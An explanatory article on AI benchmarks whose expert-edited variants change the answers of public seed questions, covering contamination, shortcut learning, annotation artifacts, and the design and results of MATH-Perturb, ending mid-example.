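# Expert-written benchmarks with changed answers and independently checked keys

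## What does it mean to get a test question right by a shortcut?

A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions that researchers use to measure and compare AI systems. Each question has an answer key, the answer that counts as correct, and a system's score is usually the share of questions on which its answer matches the key. The systems here are mostly language models, programs that learn to produce text from very large collections of text, much of it from the web.

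For some benchmarks, an expert takes an existing, usually public question (the seed question) and changes a few words or numbers to make a variant with a different correct answer. Someone else then checks the new answer independently. Anyone who writes, edits, labels or checks these questions is an annotator, whether a doctoral student in mathematics or a crowd worker who does small paid tasks through a website.

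All this work is needed because an ordinary score records only whether an answer is right. *From Small to Large* (Nananukul and Kejriwal, 2026), a study of fourteen current models on medical questions, points out that a model gets the same mark whether it reasons through a case, recognises the answer among the options, or remembers the question from training. A shortcut is a way of reaching the correct answer without the ability the test is meant to measure. A correct answer reached by a shortcut is poor evidence of how the model would do on an unpublished case.

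### An example with pens

Here is an invented question: if a pack of 3 pens costs £2, how much do 12 pens cost? Twelve pens make four packs, so the answer is £8. Suppose this question has been on the web for years, and an expert now writes two variants of it.

| Version | Offer | Working | Cost of 12 pens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed question | £2 for a pack of 3 | 4 packs at £2 | £8 |
| Variant, same method | £2 for a pack of 4 | 3 packs at £2 | £6 |
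| Variant, new method | £2 for a pack of 3, with every pack after the third at half price | 3 packs at £2, then 1 pack at £1 | £7 |

A model that has memorized the seed question's wording and its answer, £8, gets that question right and both variants wrong. A model that has learned a routine (divide the pens by the pack size, multiply by the price) correctly answers £8 for the seed question and £6 for one variant, but it also answers £8 for the half-price offer, which is wrong, because the routine has no step for a discount. Only a model that works from the offer as stated can get all three right, and the seed question alone can't distinguish it from the other two.

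### Recalling the answer

A model can only repeat an answer that was in its training data, so this shortcut depends on contamination, the presence of test questions or close copies in that data. Contamination happens easily because developers train on text from the web, where benchmarks are posted, often in many copies. In *BenchMarker*, Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues (2026) searched the web for questions from twelve multiple-choice benchmarks. For TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, they found 47% of the items online, word for word or nearly so. They did not count pages that merely contained the relevant fact. The web is only a stand-in for training data, which most developers do not fully disclose. The search tool missed many copies that human searchers found, so the 47% figure for items online is more likely too low than too high.

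When developers publish their training data, researchers can search it for test questions. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched Olmo 3's training data and found at least 49.5% of the test questions from ZebraLogic, a benchmark of logic puzzles, verbatim in one of the training sets. The Olmo team reports scores on ZebraLogic and has since fixed the error.

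Finding a copy of a test question in the training data does not prove that the model relies on it. In *Measuring AI Reasoning*, Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) use "memorisation" only for near-exact reproduction of text that a model has seen before, which typically fails when the wording changes by more than a little. Nananukul and Kejriwal tested for something similar by showing each model only the answer options and asking it to write the question. The strongest models succeeded on one question in four. They may have inferred some of those questions from unusual options, and failing to reconstruct a question does not show that it was new to the model. But accuracy held up on the questions that the models could not reconstruct, which suggests that memory of exact questions did not account for most of the score.

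### Recalling the method

Nwadike and colleagues also describe a looser form of contamination, distinct from the leaking of test questions. In what they call task contamination, a model has trained on a benchmark's practice questions. They compare a model that has seen three school-maths word problems with one that has seen 10,000. The first may still have to work through several steps to solve the next problem, while the second may only have to complete a familiar pattern.

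Spiesberger and colleagues found evidence for an effect of this sort when they searched Olmo 3's training data for semantic duplicates. These are training items that differ from a test question in wording but pose the same task or supply the idea needed to solve it. The search covered all of the later-stage training data and a 1% sample of the rest. Every problem in MBPP, a set of short programming exercises, had at least one semantic duplicate, as did 76% of the problems from CodeForces, a programming competition site.

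They then measured how such items affect a score. They took half the questions in MuSR, a benchmark of reasoning puzzles in story form, and trained Olmo 3 on duplicates of them with worked answers. When they tested the model on both halves, accuracy had risen by about 20 percentage points on each, including the held-out half, but had stayed flat on a related set of detective puzzles. That last comparison is weak because the model scored close to chance on the detective puzzles before the training. Memorized answers to the duplicated questions cannot explain the gain on the held-out half, so the training evidently taught the model something that worked on MuSR questions in general.

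People learn methods from examples too, and a pupil who recognises a pack-of-pens problem and divides has done nothing wrong. Recalling a method becomes a shortcut when a model applies it without checking that the question still meets its conditions. Huang, Guo and colleagues (2025) reported this behaviour in *MATH-Perturb*, using competition problems with edits of the half-price kind. They call an edit a hard perturbation if the seed question's method no longer works, and a simple perturbation if it still does, as with the change to packs of 4. Scores on the seed questions could not have revealed this behaviour, because the method works on those questions whether or not the model checks.

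### Regularities left by question writers

A model can also score well without remembering the question or using a proper method, by exploiting habits of the people who wrote the test. A well-known case is SNLI, a benchmark in which the model reads two sentences and decides whether the first makes the second definitely true (entailment), definitely false (contradiction) or neither (neutral). Its makers showed crowd workers a photo caption and asked them to write one sentence of each type. *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020), which proposed testing models on groups of slightly edited versions of a question, reports that the words "sleeping", "tv" and "cat" almost never appear in SNLI's entailment examples but often appear in its contradictions.

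Nothing about entailment itself makes the word "cat" rare in entailed sentences. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) found this pattern in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* and attributed it to the tricks crowd workers used to save time. A worker who needs a false sentence about people doing something can write that they are sleeping, which contradicts almost any activity. Many of the photos showed dogs, so a worker could write a false sentence by changing the dog to a cat.

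To test how well these habits predicted the labels, Gururangan and colleagues trained a simple word-counting program on the second sentences alone. It chose the right label for 67% of the test items, compared with 34% for always guessing the most common label. Three high-performing systems of the time scored between 84.7% and 86.5% on the whole test, but between 69.4% and 72.7% on the items that the word-counting program got wrong. Those items may also be harder for other reasons, so the clues may not explain the whole gap.

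DROP is a benchmark of questions that require counting and arithmetic over a paragraph of text. Gardner and colleagues note that 2 is the most frequent answer to its "How many" questions, so a system that doesn't understand the paragraph does best by answering 2. Questions about the order of events also tend to follow the order of the paragraph. Gardner and colleagues call such regularities systematic gaps. An ordinary test fails to expose them because its makers usually collect the training and test questions in one process and then split them at random, so a rule that exploits the writers' habits works equally well on both.

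Newer benchmarks still have this problem. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model to pick the correct option with the question hidden. It scored 39% on MMLU, a broad set of four-option exam questions, where chance is 25%. On MMLU-Pro, a successor with ten options, it scored 41%, where chance is 10%. The makers of MMLU-Pro had used a language model to write the extra wrong options, and these seem easier to tell from the right one. These figures show how well a model can do when it is trained to find clues in the options. Without that training, the same model scored only 23% on MMLU-Pro, and Chandak and colleagues caution that a model that also sees the question might not use those clues.

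A model that sees only the options can sometimes answer correctly without cheating. Balepur and colleagues describe a question whose options are Styrofoam plates, motor oil, medicine and a soda can. A model might choose the can because it is the only drink in the list. Or it might infer that the question is about recycling, because the other items do not degrade, and answer that question. Balepur and colleagues treat only the first route as a worrying shortcut, and they flag an item when models choose the right option but guess the wrong question.

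A blunter check is to remove the answer options. When Nananukul and Kejriwal did this with their medical questions, average accuracy fell from 82.3% to 50.9%. Part of that drop occurs because naming a diagnosis unaided is harder than choosing one from four, for doctors as well as models.

### From minimal pairs to Winograd schemas

The method of changing one small thing and observing the effect is older than language models. Linguists use minimal pairs, which are two words that differ in a single sound and have different meanings, such as "pat" and "bat". This pair shows that *p* and *b* are separate sounds in English, because nothing else could account for the difference in meaning. *BLiMP* (Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues, 2019) applies the method to whole sentences. It uses 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs, such as "The cats annoy Tim" and "The cats annoys Tim", to test whether a language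 model gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability.

In 2010 the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed a test of machine understanding on the same principle. Two years later, Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern set it out in full in *The Winograd Schema Challenge*. The test is named after Terry Winograd, whose 1972 thesis contained the original example. A Winograd schema is a pair of sentences that differ in a word or two and contain an ambiguous pronoun. For example, in "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big", "it" refers to the trophy. If "big" is changed to "small", "it" refers to the suitcase.

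Levesque and colleagues required the swap because they worried that an unintended bias in the questions could let a program answer them without any comprehension. In *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*, Kocijan, Davis and colleagues (2022) explain that a clue in the part of the sentence that stays the same, such as the order of the two nouns, points to the same answer in both versions, so it is right for one and wrong for the other. If the testers pick one version of each pair at random, a program that follows the clue should do no better than chance on average.

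At a 2016 competition, the best of six systems scored 58% on a qualifying set of pronoun problems. By November 2019, systems that used large language models had passed 90% on the Winograd schemas, the main test. Kocijan and colleagues do not take this as proof of common sense, and they describe flaws in the test. In 37 of the 273 standard sentences (13.6%), simple word association was enough to find the answer. In one example, a tree has crashed through a roof and something needs repairing. A system can pick the roof because people often speak of repairing roofs and seldom of repairing trees. Leakage from training data may also have helped. Levesque and colleagues had assumed that the answers were not yet on the web, but the collection itself was public.

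So the pairing cancels clues in the words that stay the same. It doesn't remove clues in the word that changes, and it gives little protection once both sentences and their answers are in the training data. Benchmarks of edited questions use pairing differently, by matching a seed question that the model may well have seen with a new variant.

### Other defences

Editing public questions is one of several defences. Test makers can also keep the questions or the answer key secret. Nananukul and Kejriwal could not use the official test set of MedMCQA, a medical benchmark, because its answers are private and only a leaderboard can score responses. Test makers can also write new questions, which catch systems fitted to the old ones. Kocijan and colleagues recall that most entrants in the 2016 competition had built in only the knowledge that the published examples required, and that their systems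 did no better than chance on new examples. Finally, developers can search the training data for test questions and delete those they find. However, when Spiesberger and colleagues tried the standard methods on the semantic duplicates in Olmo 3's data, no single method removed more than about 6.5% of them.

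## Why should every edit change the correct answer?

Huang and colleagues gave their annotators two rules for editing the competition problems in MATH-Perturb. The first was to make minimal edits, so that each variant stayed close to its seed question and made a model more likely to rely on memory. The second, the changed-answer rule, was that the variant's correct answer had to differ from the seed question's, so that a model repeating a memorized answer would get the question wrong.

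### Reciting and solving

Suppose a model recites a memorized answer to a seed question with probability *r*, and otherwise tries to solve the question and succeeds with probability *s*. The recited answer is right for the seed question, so accuracy there is *r* + (1 − *r*)*s*. On an equally hard variant with a new answer, reciting always fails, so accuracy is (1 − *r*)*s*, which is lower by *r*.

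Take *r* = 0.2 and *s* = 0.7, with 100 questions of each kind:

| What the model does | Questions | Seed question | Variant, new answer | Variant, same answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recites | 20 | right | wrong | right |
| Solves correctly | 56 | right | right | right |
| Tries and fails | 24 | wrong | wrong | wrong |
| Accuracy | | 76% | 56% | 76% |

If the edits leave the correct answers unchanged, the model still gets marks for the 20 answers it recites, so there is no gap between its scores on the original and edited questions.

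The 20-point gap overstates how much memory inflated the seed score. A model with the same skill and no memory of the questions would score 70% on both sets. Recitation raises the seed score by only 6 points, because the model would have solved 14 of the 20 recited questions anyway. On the variants, it gets those 14 wrong, so its score falls from 70% to 56%. The seed score therefore overestimates the model's skill on fresh questions, and the variant score underestimates it.

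*The Riddle Riddle* (2026) reports evidence of both effects in nine language models. It measures how well a model had memorized a riddle by giving it the first 40% of the words, asking for an exact continuation and scoring the overlap with the real text. For each standard deviation of extra overlap, the odds of a correct answer rose by 43% on the original riddle and fell by 24% on an altered version, where the memorized answer no longer applied. If the memorized riddles had simply been easier, the odds should have risen on both versions. The study does not give a value for *r*, since it only relates overlap to accuracy across models and riddles.

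### When the two wordings behave differently

The arithmetic assumes that the model is equally good at solving both versions. A model that recites no answers but solves 76% of the seed questions and 56% of harder variants would get the same two scores.

It also assumes that both wordings trigger recitation equally often. Suppose the variant's wording triggers it with a lower probability, *q*. The gap is then *r*(1 − *s*) + *qs*. With *q* = 0.1 in the example, the gap shrinks from 20 points to 13. If the new wording stops recitation altogether, it shrinks to 6. The changed-answer rule therefore needs minimal edits alongside it, because the model is more likely to recite the memorized answer when the variant is closer to the seed question.

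### Paraphrases as a control

A paraphrase changes the wording but keeps the answer. By the same reasoning, the gap between a seed question and its paraphrase is (*r* − *q*)(1 − *s*). This gap is zero if the model recites equally often on both, and at most 6 points in the example, so paraphrasing is a poor way to detect recitation.

A score may fall on edited questions just because the new wording is awkward or unfamiliar. Testing on paraphrases that keep the original answer shows how large that fall is. If accuracy drops much further on variants with new answers, unfamiliar wording is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

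*DS-1000* (Lai, Li and colleagues, 2022), an early study that introduced a benchmark of data-science programming problems, used both kinds of edit in a pilot. The pilot drew 20 exercises from numpy-100, a set of 100 exercises for the Python library NumPy. GitHub, a site where programmers share code, holds several thousand copies of the set with solutions. Codex-002, OpenAI's code-writing model of the time, attempted each version of each exercise ten times. One exercise asks for the position of the 100th element in a 6 × 7 × 8 array. The paraphrases reworded the request or asked for the same code inside a function, while the variant with a new answer asked for the 99th element.

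Codex was right 72.5% of the time on the original exercises, 50.8% on the paraphrases and 23.6% on the variants with new answers. Its average over all the edited versions was 40.6%. New wording alone therefore lowered its score by about 22 points, either because Codex needed the exact text to recall the answer or because it handled unfamiliar phrasing badly. Its score was another 27 points lower on the variants with new answers, which is better evidence that it was reciting answers, since both edited sets had new wording. Lai and colleagues judged all the versions equally hard for people, but some may have been harder for Codex.

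Twenty exercises is a small sample, and these have unusually many copies online. On the main benchmark, drawn from questions on the programming forum Stack Overflow, the drops were much smaller, at 3.4 points for paraphrases and 9.0 for edits that changed the solution. Lai and colleagues suggest that Codex had seen those solutions less often. They also had to decide what counts as a changed answer in code, since many different programs can be correct. They required each problem's automatic tests to reject programs known to be wrong, including solutions to its edited versions.

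Paraphrases need checking too. *The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking* (2025), which compares methods of rewriting contaminated benchmarks, gives an example from TruthfulQA in which an automatic rewrite added "In the United States", which narrowed the question and made the original answer wrong. A model that answered the new question correctly would have been marked wrong, and would have appeared to be sensitive to wording.

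The same study also tested four methods that use a language model to write new questions, with new answers, from old ones. All four resisted contamination significantly better than the unmodified benchmark. Two scored about 0.97 for resistance, which means that contamination from the original questions had almost no effect on the results for individual new ones. But the four methods scored about 0.15 lower than methods that kept the meaning on fidelity, a measure of how well a rewritten benchmark preserves the original evaluation. All four change the questions much more than a minimal edit does. Moving that far from the seed question makes memory less helpful, but it also makes scores on the original and rewritten benchmarks harder to compare.

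### Counting the old answers

If an edit changes the answer, evaluators can also look for recitation in a model's wrong answers. The original-answer rate is how often a model's wrong answer to a variant matches the seed question's answer. In the example, the model gets 44 variants wrong, 20 by reciting and 24 by failing to solve them. If none of the failed attempts happens to give the old answer, the rate is 20/44, or about 45%. Under the same assumption, the general formula is *r* / [*r* + (1 − *r*)(1 − *s*)].

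In the formula, the original-answer rate depends on skill as well as recitation. If *s* rises from 0.7 to 0.95 and *r* stays at 0.2, the model makes only 4 other mistakes, so its original-answer rate rises to 83% even though it recites no more than before. The share of all its answers that match the original stays at 20%, so a comparison between models of different strength needs that figure as well.

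Studies do not always make clear whether they report a share of all answers or a share of wrong answers. Lai and colleagues found that Codex still gave the original answer in 36% of cases after an edit that changed the solution. If this is a share of all answers, it is higher than the 27.2-point difference between the two edited sets would suggest. A share of wrong answers fits almost perfectly, because Codex got 76.4% of these variants wrong and 27.2 is about 36% of 76.4. This doesn't prove which reading is right, and with 20 exercises the match could be luck.

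The rate can also mislead in several ways:

- **Few possible answers.** On a yes/no question, every wrong answer to a variant equals the old answer, so the rate is 100% whether or not the model has memorized anything. With four options, a model that picks at random among the wrong ones hits the old answer a third of the time.
- **Common answers.** Many problems have answers such as 0 or 1, and a failed attempt can easily end there. In MGSM, a set of 250 school-maths problems in several languages, 15.2% of the answers are single digits.
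- **Natural mistakes.** Python counts from zero, so the 100th element of the array has index 99, and the original solution contains the number 99. In the variant about the 99th element, the right number is 98. A programmer who forgets to subtract one will write 99, and so reproduce the original solution without ever having seen it.

A model may also overlook the edit and answer the original question. Huang and colleagues found that, for most models, the original answer accounted for less than 10% of errors on their hard perturbations. These errors mostly came from ignoring the changed condition, and there was little sign that the models were reciting memorized text.

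A result in *LastingBench* (2025) is open to the same doubt. The study rewrote HotpotQA questions to contradict the originals, and Claude 3 Haiku still gave the original answer to 40% of them. *LastingBench* attributes this to memorized answers. But HotpotQA supplies passages to answer from, and if a passage still contained the old answer, a model that missed the change in the question could have taken the answer from there without remembering it. Scores also fell notably on rewordings with the same meaning, so these models were sensitive to phrasing too.

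Edits that fail to change the answer also make the count wrong. In *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used a program to change one number in each of a set of MGSM problems, usually by adding 1 or 2. They kept only problems that a model had already solved at least once in ten tries without writing out any reasoning, because memory is hardest to tell from quick calculation in these cases. The largest of their three main models, with 32 billion parameters, matched the old answer on 32% of the edited English problems when it answered immediately, and on 20% when it could reason in writing first.

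A check with a stronger model then suggested that about 10% of the edited questions still had their original answer. A model could give the old answer to those questions by solving them correctly, so Liu and colleagues treat their figures as upper limits on memorization. The figures are also high because a problem counted as a match if the old answer appeared in any of ten attempts.

Liu and colleagues also ran a control with paraphrased problems. The same model solved 81% of the paraphrased English problems without written reasoning and 99% with it, which they take as further evidence of real reasoning. This evidence counts against memorisation that depends on exact wording, but it is weaker than the evidence from the number test because a model could match a paraphrase to the original story and repeat a memorised answer that is still correct.

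### Memorized methods

The changed-answer rule detects a model that repeats the original answer, but not one that reuses the original method when it still works, as it does when only the pack size changes in the pens example.

Fu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) used this method to test for memorized answers in *GeoLaux*, a benchmark of geometry problems from Chinese high-school entrance exams. They chose 159 calculation problems with shorter solutions, because models do best on these and any help from memory should show up most clearly. They used Gemini 3 Pro to change the numbers while keeping the shapes, the relations between them and the quantity asked for the same, and people then checked the results.

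None of the five models tested showed a significant change in performance. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-VL-32B never gave an old answer. Claude 4.5 and o3 each gave old answers to 1.3% of the 159 problems (about two), and GPT-4.1 to 2.5% (about four). These are shares of all answers, so in the recite-or-solve model they estimate *r* directly. A model that recited 2% of the time would still have about a one-in-25 chance of giving no old answers in 159 problems, so a count of zero doesn't rule out some reciting.

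The test by Fu and colleagues supports the conclusion that the models were not reciting answers, but not the broader conclusion that they were "engaging in genuine reasoning". In one of the problems, two chords cross inside a circle and the solver has to find a length. The edit doubles the given length from 5 to 10, and the answer doubles too, from 3 + √2 to 6 + 2√2. The five steps of the published solution work for both versions with only the numbers changed, so a model that had memorized those steps would pass.

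Detecting a memorized method requires a hard perturbation. Even then, the old answer alone may not show whether the model reused the old method or recalled the memorized answer. In the half-price version of the pens question, both give £8.

### When changing every answer leaves a clue

The changed-answer rule is meant to catch models that have memorized the answer to a particular question. Models can also exploit question writers' habits, and changing every answer can be the wrong policy for that kind of shortcut. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues, some of whom had worked on contrast sets a year earlier, make this argument in *Competency Problems* (2021).

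Gardner and colleagues start from the strict standard that, in a test of language understanding, no single word should by itself help predict the correct label. They call a task that meets this standard for every word a competency problem. Suppose a model has to label reviews as positive or negative. The word "amazing" can appear in praise, in sarcasm or after "not", so a reader who understands English does not decide on that word alone. In a fair test, half of the reviews that contain "amazing" should be positive. Gardner and colleagues accept that "amazing" is more common in positive reviews, but they argue that a system can exploit this pattern without understanding the review.

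Human writers do not produce such balanced data. Gardner and colleagues model the bias as a filter. Suppose a writer draws examples from a balanced pool, but discards half of the negative ones that contain "amazing" and draws new ones instead. Two-thirds of the remaining "amazing" examples are then positive. In general, if the writer rejects these negative examples with probability *b*, the positive share is 1/(2 − *b*). Collecting more data in the same way does not help, because the share stays at two-thirds while random variation shrinks, which makes the false clue easier to detect.

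Suppose annotators reverse the sentiment of every one of these reviews but leave "amazing" in place. Two-thirds of the edited reviews with "amazing" are then negative, so the word still predicts the label, but in the opposite direction. If the annotators instead reverse the sentiment in a random half of the reviews, 50% of those with "amazing" are positive and the word no longer predicts the label.

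Gardner and colleagues prove a general version of this. Editing removes the link between a word and the label in only three cases: the original data had no bias, the edits change the label half the time, or every edit reverses whether the word is present. The third case makes no sense for language because it would mean adding every absent word to every text, so they recommend changing the label about half the time. The proof assumes that the chance of changing a label doesn't depend on which words the annotator changes. They acknowledge that human edits can't realistically meet this assumption, and offer the result as guidance for monitoring a dataset.

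They then examined edits from two of the contrast sets. In BoolQ, a benchmark of yes/no questions about a paragraph, 43% of the edited questions containing the typical word had a changed answer. Many words predicted the answer in the original questions, but almost none detectably did so after editing. In a set of IMDb film reviews, every edit reversed the sentiment, and words predicted the sentiment about as well as before. This is probably because annotators reverse a review by replacing words such as "amazing" with words such as "awful", which predict the sentiment just as well. With only two datasets, whose texts differ so much, the comparison illustrates the theory but does little to confirm it.

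The result applies to the edited questions on their own. If a test includes each seed question and its reversed variant, clues in the unchanged words cancel out, as in a Winograd schema.

For problems with numerical answers, the two recommendations barely conflict, because knowing that the answer is no longer 8 tells a model almost nothing about the new one. When there are fewer possible answers, knowing the rule helps a model guess. On a four-option question, a model that remembers the old answer and knows that it must have changed can rule out one option, which raises its chance of guessing correctly from 25% to 33%. On a yes/no question, it can reverse the old answer and be right every time.

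For yes/no tests, it makes sense to change the answer in a random half of the variants and keep it in the rest. A model that recites remembered answers will score *r* + (1 − *r*)*s* on the half with unchanged answers and (1 − *r*)*s* on the other half. If the halves are equally hard and equally likely to trigger recitation, the difference between the two scores is again *r*, and a model can no longer gain by always reversing the answer it remembers.

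## How was MATH-Perturb built, and what did it find?

Huang and colleagues at Princeton University and Google wanted to test for memorized methods as well as memorized answers. So they gave each seed question two variants, as in the pens example. One was a simple perturbation and the other a hard perturbation, and both had a changed answer.

### Choosing the seed questions

The seed questions come from MATH, a benchmark of problems from American high-school mathematics competitions. MATH has 12,500 problems, 7,500 for training and 5,000 for testing, according to the *MATH Level 5* page by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. The best models were already solving more than 90% of MATH, so Huang and colleagues used only level-5 problems, the hardest on its five-level scale.

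MATH-Perturb draws on both the training and test splits of the MATH benchmark. Developers may train on the training split but not on the test split. If editing the questions lowers a model's accuracy more on the training split, the model had probably learned those particular questions. The comparison is imperfect because both splits are on the web, so test problems may also have entered training data.

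### Writing a simple and a hard variant

Twelve doctoral students wrote the variants. They had degrees in mathematics, research experience in machine learning theory or a record in mathematical competitions.

To illustrate the two kinds of edit, Huang and colleagues use a problem about the range of a function, meaning the set of values that *y* can take:

| Version | Function | Simplified form | Range |
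|---|---|---|---|
| Seed question | *y* = (*x*² + 3*x* + 2)/(*x* + 1) | *x* + 2, with *x* ≠ −1 | every number except 1 |
| Simple variant | *y* = (*x*² + 3*x* + 2)/(*x* + 2) | *x* + 1, with *x* ≠ −2 | every number except −1 |
| Hard variant | *y* = (*x*² + 3*x* + 2)/*x* | *x* + 3 + 2/*x*, with *x* ≠ 0 | every number up to 3 − 2√2 and from 3 + 2√2 |

The numerator equals (*x* + 1)(*x* + 2), so dividing by *x* + 1 or *x* + 2 cancels a factor and leaves a straight line with one point missing. Dividing by *x* cancels no factor and gives *x* + 3 + 2/*x*. The solver has to notice that *x* + 2/*x* is at least 2√2 when *x* is positive and at most −2√2 when *x* is negative, so the range has a gap from about 0.17 to about 5.83.

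GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, used the old method on the hard variant. It wrote that *y* grows without limit in both directions, ruled out a single value and answered "every number except 0". The overview figure in the paper's first version also contains an error. Its ranges for the seed question and the simple variant leave out −1 and −2, the forbidden values of *x*, instead of 1 and −1, the missing values of *y*.

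Most of the simple variants only change the numbers. For the hard variants, the annotators might raise the degree of a polynomial, make a number too large for the solver to try every case, or remove a symmetry that had made the seed question easy. Their instructions said that a hard variant should need deeper understanding and harder problem-solving skills. A hard variant is therefore typically more difficult than its seed question and also needs a different method, which makes a lower score harder to interpret.

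### Checking the answers

Each annotator double-checked their own work, and another annotator then independently validated every answer. After Huang and colleagues removed several variants that failed these checks, 279 pairs remained, 164 from the training split and 115 from the test split. The two algebra categories account for 127 of the pairs, and geometry for only 21.

The team also looked for possible mistakes in the answer key by comparing it with the answers of o1-mini, an OpenAI model trained to reason at length before it answers. They reviewed every problem on which the two differed and confirmed that the key was right. In the published results, o1-mini's answer differs from the key on 74 of the 558 variants. This check can't catch an error in the key if o1-mini gave the same wrong answer.

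### Measuring how close the variants are

Huang and colleagues also measured how close each variant stayed to its seed question. One measure was edit distance, the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into another, divided by the length of the seed question. In the range example, if one writes the hard variant's denominator as *x* + 0, both variants are one character away from the seed question, so edit distance can't distinguish the edit that preserves the method from the one that makes it fail.

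Their other measure uses embeddings, lists of numbers that a model assigns to texts so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. For each variant, they ranked all 279 seed questions by the similarity of their embeddings to the variant's. The variant scored 1 if its own seed question came first, 1/2 if second, 1/3 if third, and so on. The average score was 0.995 for the simple variants and 0.986 for the hard ones.

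A variant's score drops by at least a half if it is closer to some other seed question than to its own, so these averages imply that this happened to at most 3 simple variants and 8 hard variants. By this measure, the hard variants stayed almost as recognisable as the simple ones. The test is fairly easy, though, because each variant was compared with only 278 seed questions besides its own. More problems would resemble one another in the full MATH collection.

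### Scores on the three sets

Huang and colleagues tested 18 models on the seed questions, the simple variants (MATH-P-Simple) and the hard variants (MATH-P-Hard). The models had to reason in writing, without worked examples or tools. Huang and colleagues ruled out tools because a short program that tries every case makes many of the problems trivial. The table gives accuracy in per cent for seven of the models, and the drops in percentage points.

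| Model | Seed questions | Simple variants | Hard variants | Drop from seed to hard | Drop from simple to hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3 | 95.0 | 78.5 | 15.8 | 16.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5 | 91.0 | 78.1 | 14.3 | 12.9 |
| o1-preview | 87.8 | 87.8 | 72.4 | 15.4 | 15.4 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 77.8 | 77.4 | 56.6 | 21.1 | 20.8 |
| GPT-4o | 67.0 | 62.0 | 39.4 | 27.6 | 22.6 |
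| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.5 | 58.4 | 38.7 | 25.8 | 19.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 36.6 | 31.5 | 10.0 | 26.5 | 21.5 |

In their abstract, Huang and colleagues report drops of 16.49 points for o1-mini and 12.9 for Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking without saying that the baseline is the score on the simple variants. Measured from the seed questions, the drops on the hard variants are 15.78 and 14.33 points. The choice of baseline matters more for some weaker models, such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose drop is 6 points larger when measured from the seed questions.

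The simple variants are arguably a good baseline. The original answer is wrong on both the simple and hard variants, so if a model is equally likely to recite from memory on both, the accuracy gap between them comes from the change of method and the added difficulty. The gap between the seed questions and the simple variants then separately measures how much the model depended on the original numbers and answers.

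That second gap was small for most models. o1-mini's score rose by 0.7 points, or two questions, while GPT-4o's fell by 5.0 points and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's by 6.1. Older models reportedly lost 58% to 80% of their original score on Functional-MATH, an earlier benchmark that also changed the numbers in MATH problems. Huang and colleagues take the contrast as a sign that newer models handle such changes better.

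### Training questions and test questions

The split between training and test problems helps explain the small losses on simple variants. From the seed questions to the simple variants, average accuracy across all 18 models fell by 4.2 points on the training split but by only 0.1 points on the test split. Without MetaMath-13B, a small model specialised in mathematics, the average loss on the training split is 3.0 points. MetaMath-13B fell from 32.3% to 7.3% on the training split and rose from 5.2% to 7.8% on the test split, as one would expect if it had memorized training questions.

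Not every model follows the pattern. GPT-4 Turbo lost 6 points on the test split and gained 1 on the training split. With 115 test problems, 6 points is only seven questions, so differences of this size may be due to chance.

The larger fall from simple to hard variants shows no such dependence on the split, averaging 16.8 points for problems from the training split and 18.1 for those from the test split. If models had struggled with the hard variants mainly because they had memorized solutions to particular training problems, the fall should have been larger on the training split. The result fits better with the other explanations, that the hard variants are harder problems or that models had learned methods from many similar problems and applied them too readily. Models may also have seen the test problems, so the result can't rule out that they memorized particular ones.

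### The age of the models

Almost all of the 18 models date from 2024, and today's models are much stronger. Huang and colleagues later added models from early 2025 to the project's website, including DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and other researchers have since run newer models on the same items. The seed benchmark, MATH, has become too easy to separate the leading models. On Vals AI's *MATH 500* (2026), a leaderboard for a selection of MATH problems, the top score had reached 96.4% by January 2026, and the company no longer runs the test on new models.

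Results from other sets of edited problems suggest that the kind of edit still affects models' scores. GPT-5 lost only 0.8 points on *MathRobust-LV* (2025), which rewords problems, but it was among the models whose scores fell on *RIDE* (2025), which uses a language model to make competition problems harder.

### Two wrong answers in detail

To find out why models got hard variants wrong, Huang and colleagues looked at the problems where a model had solved the seed question or the simple variant but failed on the hard one. There were 56 of these for o1-mini and 115 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For each problem, they could compare the wrong answer with the correct solution to the easier version.

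In one MATH-Perturb example, the seed question is to find the probability that three people chosen at random from ten at a round table are sitting in consecutive seats. There are 120 ways to choose three people from ten. Ten of those choices are consecutive, one for each person who could be in the middle, so the answer is 10/120 = 1/12.

In the hard variant, the three people present in a set order. The first presenter must sit next to the second, and the second next to the third. There are now 10 × 9 × 8 = 720 ordered choices. The second presenter must sit between the other two and can be in any of ten seats, and the other two can sit either way round. That makes 20 successful choices, so the answer is 20/720 = 1/36.

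Claude 3.5 Sonnet correctly reasoned that the three presenters must occupy consecutive seats, but then answered 1/12, which satisfies the old condition instead of the new one. When three people sit in a row, the second presenter is not in the middle in two-thirds of the orders. Huang and colleagues ran the problem 20 times, and Claude answered correctly in ten runs and made this mistake in three of the other ten. People could easily make the same mistake without having seen the seed question, so the example is consistent with memorization but doesn't prove it.

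The other example uses the floor function, written ⌊ ⌋, which rounds a number down to a whole number. The seed question asks for all integers *n* with ⌊*n*²/4⌋ − ⌊*n*/2⌋² = 2. If *n* is even, the left side is 0. If *n* is odd, so that *n* = 2*m* + 1, the left side is *m*. So *m* is 2, and the only solution is *n* = 5.

The hard variant replaces the 4 with 9 and the 2 inside the brackets with 3, and asks for the smallest solution. There are now three cases, according to the remainder when *n* is divided by 3:

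- **Remainder 0.** The left side is always 0, so there is no solution.
- **Remainder 1.** With *n* = 3*k* + 1, the left side is ⌊(6*k* + 1)/9⌋. This equals 2 when *k* is 3 or 4, so *n* is 10 or 13.
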